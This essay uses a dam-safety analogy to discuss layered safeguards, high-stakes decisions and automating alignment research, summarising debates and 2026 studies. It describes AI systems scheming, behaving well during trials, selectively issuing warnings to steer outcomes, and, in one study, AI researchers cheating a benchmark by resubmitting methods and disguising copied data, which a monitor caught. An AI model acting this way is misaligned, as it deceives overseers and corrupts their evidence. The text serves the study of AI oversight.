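These calculations can mislead people who apply them to one step at a time. Suppose the system that controls the gates gives a dangerous order in one year out of 100. A night crew, an alarm and a mechanical limit on the gates each independently fail to stop such an order one time in ten. The chance of a disaster is then 1 in 100,000 a year, and the average loss is $10,000 a year.

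Three departments each consider removing one of these safeguards to save 1 million a year. Each calculates that, with the other two in place, the average yearly loss will rise by only 90,000, and each goes ahead. Together they save 3 million a year but add almost 10 million to the average yearly loss. If they discover this ten years later, there may be nobody left who knows how to work the gates by hand. To avoid this, someone has to calculate the effect of removing all three safeguards before any is removed.

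A low threshold also gives power to whoever issues the warnings. If empty reservoirs served a system's goals, the system could issue 400 false warnings for every true one. An operator who couldn't tell them apart would still do better by acting on every warning, even though the false ones would cost 800 million.

The system could influence events without giving a false warning. Suppose 40 dams in the region are above the threshold, and it warns only about the 20 that supply one irrigation company's rivals. Every warning is worth acting on, but the company ends up with most of the water. A record of the warnings' accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because it would leave out the other 20 dams. The operators could instead require a probability for every dam on a fixed schedule and audit some of the dams given low probabilities.

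### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano's 2021 post "Low-Stakes Alignment" draws a related distinction. A setting is *low-stakes* if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, and people care only about the system's average performance over a period long enough for them to notice its errors and retrain it. It is *high-stakes* if a few bad decisions can do serious damage before anyone can correct them.

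The stakes of a decision depend on how quickly people notice errors as well as on how large the errors are. If the system sets the dam's drainage pumps badly and wastes $1,000 worth of electricity a day, the operator will see it on the next bill, and she doesn't need to understand how the system chooses the settings. If the same bad settings also wash a little soil out of the foundation every day, and nobody can tell for 20 years, the stakes are high.

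A trial can turn some high-stakes decisions into low-stakes ones if people learn something from it before they go further. Making the plan smaller isn't enough, because the gain and the loss shrink in proportion and the threshold stays the same. Suppose the operator is 95 percent sure of the sealing compound, and a trial on a few small dams would expose 99 percent of unsound plans, at a cost of 1 billion whenever the plan is unsound. If the compound passes, she can be 99.95 percent sure of it, which is above the threshold. Going ahead without the trial would lose 49 billion on average, while trying the compound first would gain about 400 million. But if the trial would expose only 90 percent of unsound plans, a pass would make her only 99.5 percent sure, and she should still reject the plan.

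Reversibility also helps, by reducing the loss from acting on a false claim. The operator can close the gates again, and next winter's rain will refill the reservoir. The main irreversible danger is that lowering the reservoir could make the upstream face slump, but she can avoid this by lowering it at a rate engineers already know is safe. She can also lower the water in stages and watch the springs below the dam. But the springs below any dam slow when the water drops, so before each stage she should ask the system for a forecast that would be wrong if there were no channel.

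Waiting isn't always the reversible choice. If she leaves the reservoir full while she gathers evidence, she may lose the dam.

Other decisions stay high-stakes whatever precautions people take. A compound that takes 30 years to react with clay will pass any trial of reasonable length. Some harms appear only at full scale, and a deceptive system may behave well throughout a trial if it has nothing to gain by misbehaving during it. People also can't take back a published recipe for a virus, even if they released only a few copies at first.

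### Asking AI how to make AI safe

Advice from an AI about how to make AI safe combines most of these difficulties. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. They argue that the plan could fail disastrously even if no system deliberately sabotages the research.

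Scientists usually correct their mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may deploy it before they find the mistake.

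Bowkis and colleagues also worry that people will count the same evidence more than once. They imagine ten AI-written papers that each suggest the next system isn't scheming but all rest on the same unnoticed assumption. Suppose people start at even odds, and each study would miss a scheming system half the time. If the studies are independent, people can be 99.9 percent sure the system isn't scheming after ten studies that find no scheming. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and all ten studies would miss scheming in that case, people can be only about 91 percent sure. Every paper could be careful and correct given its assumption, and the conclusion would fall far short of the threshold for a plan like the sealing compound.

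In 2022, Jan Leike proposed aiming first for a system just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research, then letting it help with the rest while people evaluate its work. John Wentworth objected that only a tiny fraction of all the ten-page proposals that would look good to a human reviewer are actually good, because being good is a demanding extra condition.

Leike replied that if people can't recognise a good proposal, they are in trouble anyway, because human researchers couldn't convince anyone to adopt their good proposals either. This is a fair point, but human researchers mostly make honest mistakes, whereas training an AI system on approval can favor proposals that get past the reviewer. Christiano said that Wentworth's counting argument would apply to human authors too. Wentworth answered that a human author knows how she arrived at her idea and can partly trust that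 process, while for an AI system, faking a humanlike line of thought might be easier than following one.

Leike conceded part of the objection. He thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal unaided, but he was fairly optimistic about people who had AI assistants to look for flaws. He also pointed out that they could safely reject many good proposals, because they could use more computing power to produce others. They can't safely accept a bad one, which is why the threshold is so high. The dispute therefore depends on how rarely people and their assistants would be fooled, which neither side had measured.

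In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests first automating the research that people are best at evaluating. In some work, people only have to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they can test predictions and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research looks to him like normal science. Once that research is automated, he would use it to test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work, including debate and ways of detecting scheming.

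This wouldn't require people to hand over control, because they could watch the research and intervene if they saw a problem. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working but could easily fail. People might not learn to evaluate the conceptual work, the systems might sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas, or developers might not spend enough time and money on it.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can neatly separate research that is easy to check from research that is hard to check. Testing a model for bad behaviour looks like normal science, but someone has to decide which behaviours to look for and what the results mean. If AI systems make those decisions, they are already doing some of the research that people find hard to check.

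### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research that was easy to score and research that wasn't. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery. For each one, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and read each other's results.

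Each method's score on a benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The study combined these scores with a geometric mean, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 80, 80 and 10 percent, for example, have an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the AI researchers beat the best of these ideas after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the comparison favours the AI, because the 28 people had up to eight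 hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Others tried to disguise training data that copied a benchmark's format. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but note that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also limit their conclusion to failures that people already know how to measure.

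In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents without a benchmark. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 in model credit, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

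The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

The study covered only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result gives Leike some support. The human reviewers recognised the bad research, and the AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults. But the human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the papers were plainly poor. The study doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a serious flaw in work that looked excellent, as they would have to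 when judging a superintelligence's plan for making itself safe.

### Checking that people still understand

People may stop understanding AI research because there is too much of it, long before it becomes too difficult. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code on GitHub from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though cleaner code could also explain the drop.

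An October 2026 proposal would have independent auditors question the people responsible for the research. The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training, and call in its contributors at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Without AI help, the contributors would have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. Nobody would have to know everything, but every important part would need at least one person who understood it. They wouldn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that yet.

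If a team failed an audit, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the team's work until the team had filled the gap the audit found. A team that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that did. If only 5 percent would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

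Bodkin and colleagues have not yet run an audit, and their worked examples are fictional. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take the auditors about 1,000 hours. The pilot could show whether auditors agree with each other, but a high pass rate could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits are too easy. The audits also don't cover why the model behaves as it does, which is the question that matters most for safety. An engineer could pass by explaining exactly how she trained the dam system, even if she couldn't tell whether its warning was true.

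*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026), from the same month, proposes that people stop trying to read every change AI agents make to a program and instead review the decisions and agreements that all changes must respect, such as a rule that two parts of a program measure time in seconds. These are far fewer and change less often. Engineers at the dam might be unable to follow a new gate-control program, but they could approve a rule that the water may never drop faster than 30 centimetres a day and have every new version of the program checked against it.

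His argument rests on a simple model of how errors get past reviewers. If agents make r changes a day, and each relies on k recorded facts that each have a probability s of being out of date, the number of changes built on outdated facts that get through is

r × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ) × (1 − ρd)

where ρ is the share of changes that people review and d is the share of these problems that a reviewer catches. Suppose each change relies on five facts, 5 percent of facts are out of date, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the problems in what they read. If agents make 100 changes a day and people review them all, between four and five get through. If agents make 1,000 and people still review 100, about 208 get through. Keeping the records more up to date, so that only 1 percent of facts are outdated, would cut this to about 45. An automatic check on every change that caught 90 percent of the problems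 would cut it further, to about five.

These figures are illustrative, and not every change built on an outdated fact is wrong. Gholinejad found some evidence that written records drift from the software they describe. Of 452 popular GitHub projects, 49 percent had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that mentioned locations in the project, between 9.5 and 22 percent of those locations didn't exist, depending on how he counted. But files that had gone without an update through more changes to the project were no less accurate, so he couldn't show that neglect caused the errors.

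He has released software for this way of working but does not report measuring whether it reduces errors. In the released version, scripts check for outdated records, but an AI agent does the reviewing, so the engineers would have to trust the agent to tell them when a new gate program broke their rule.
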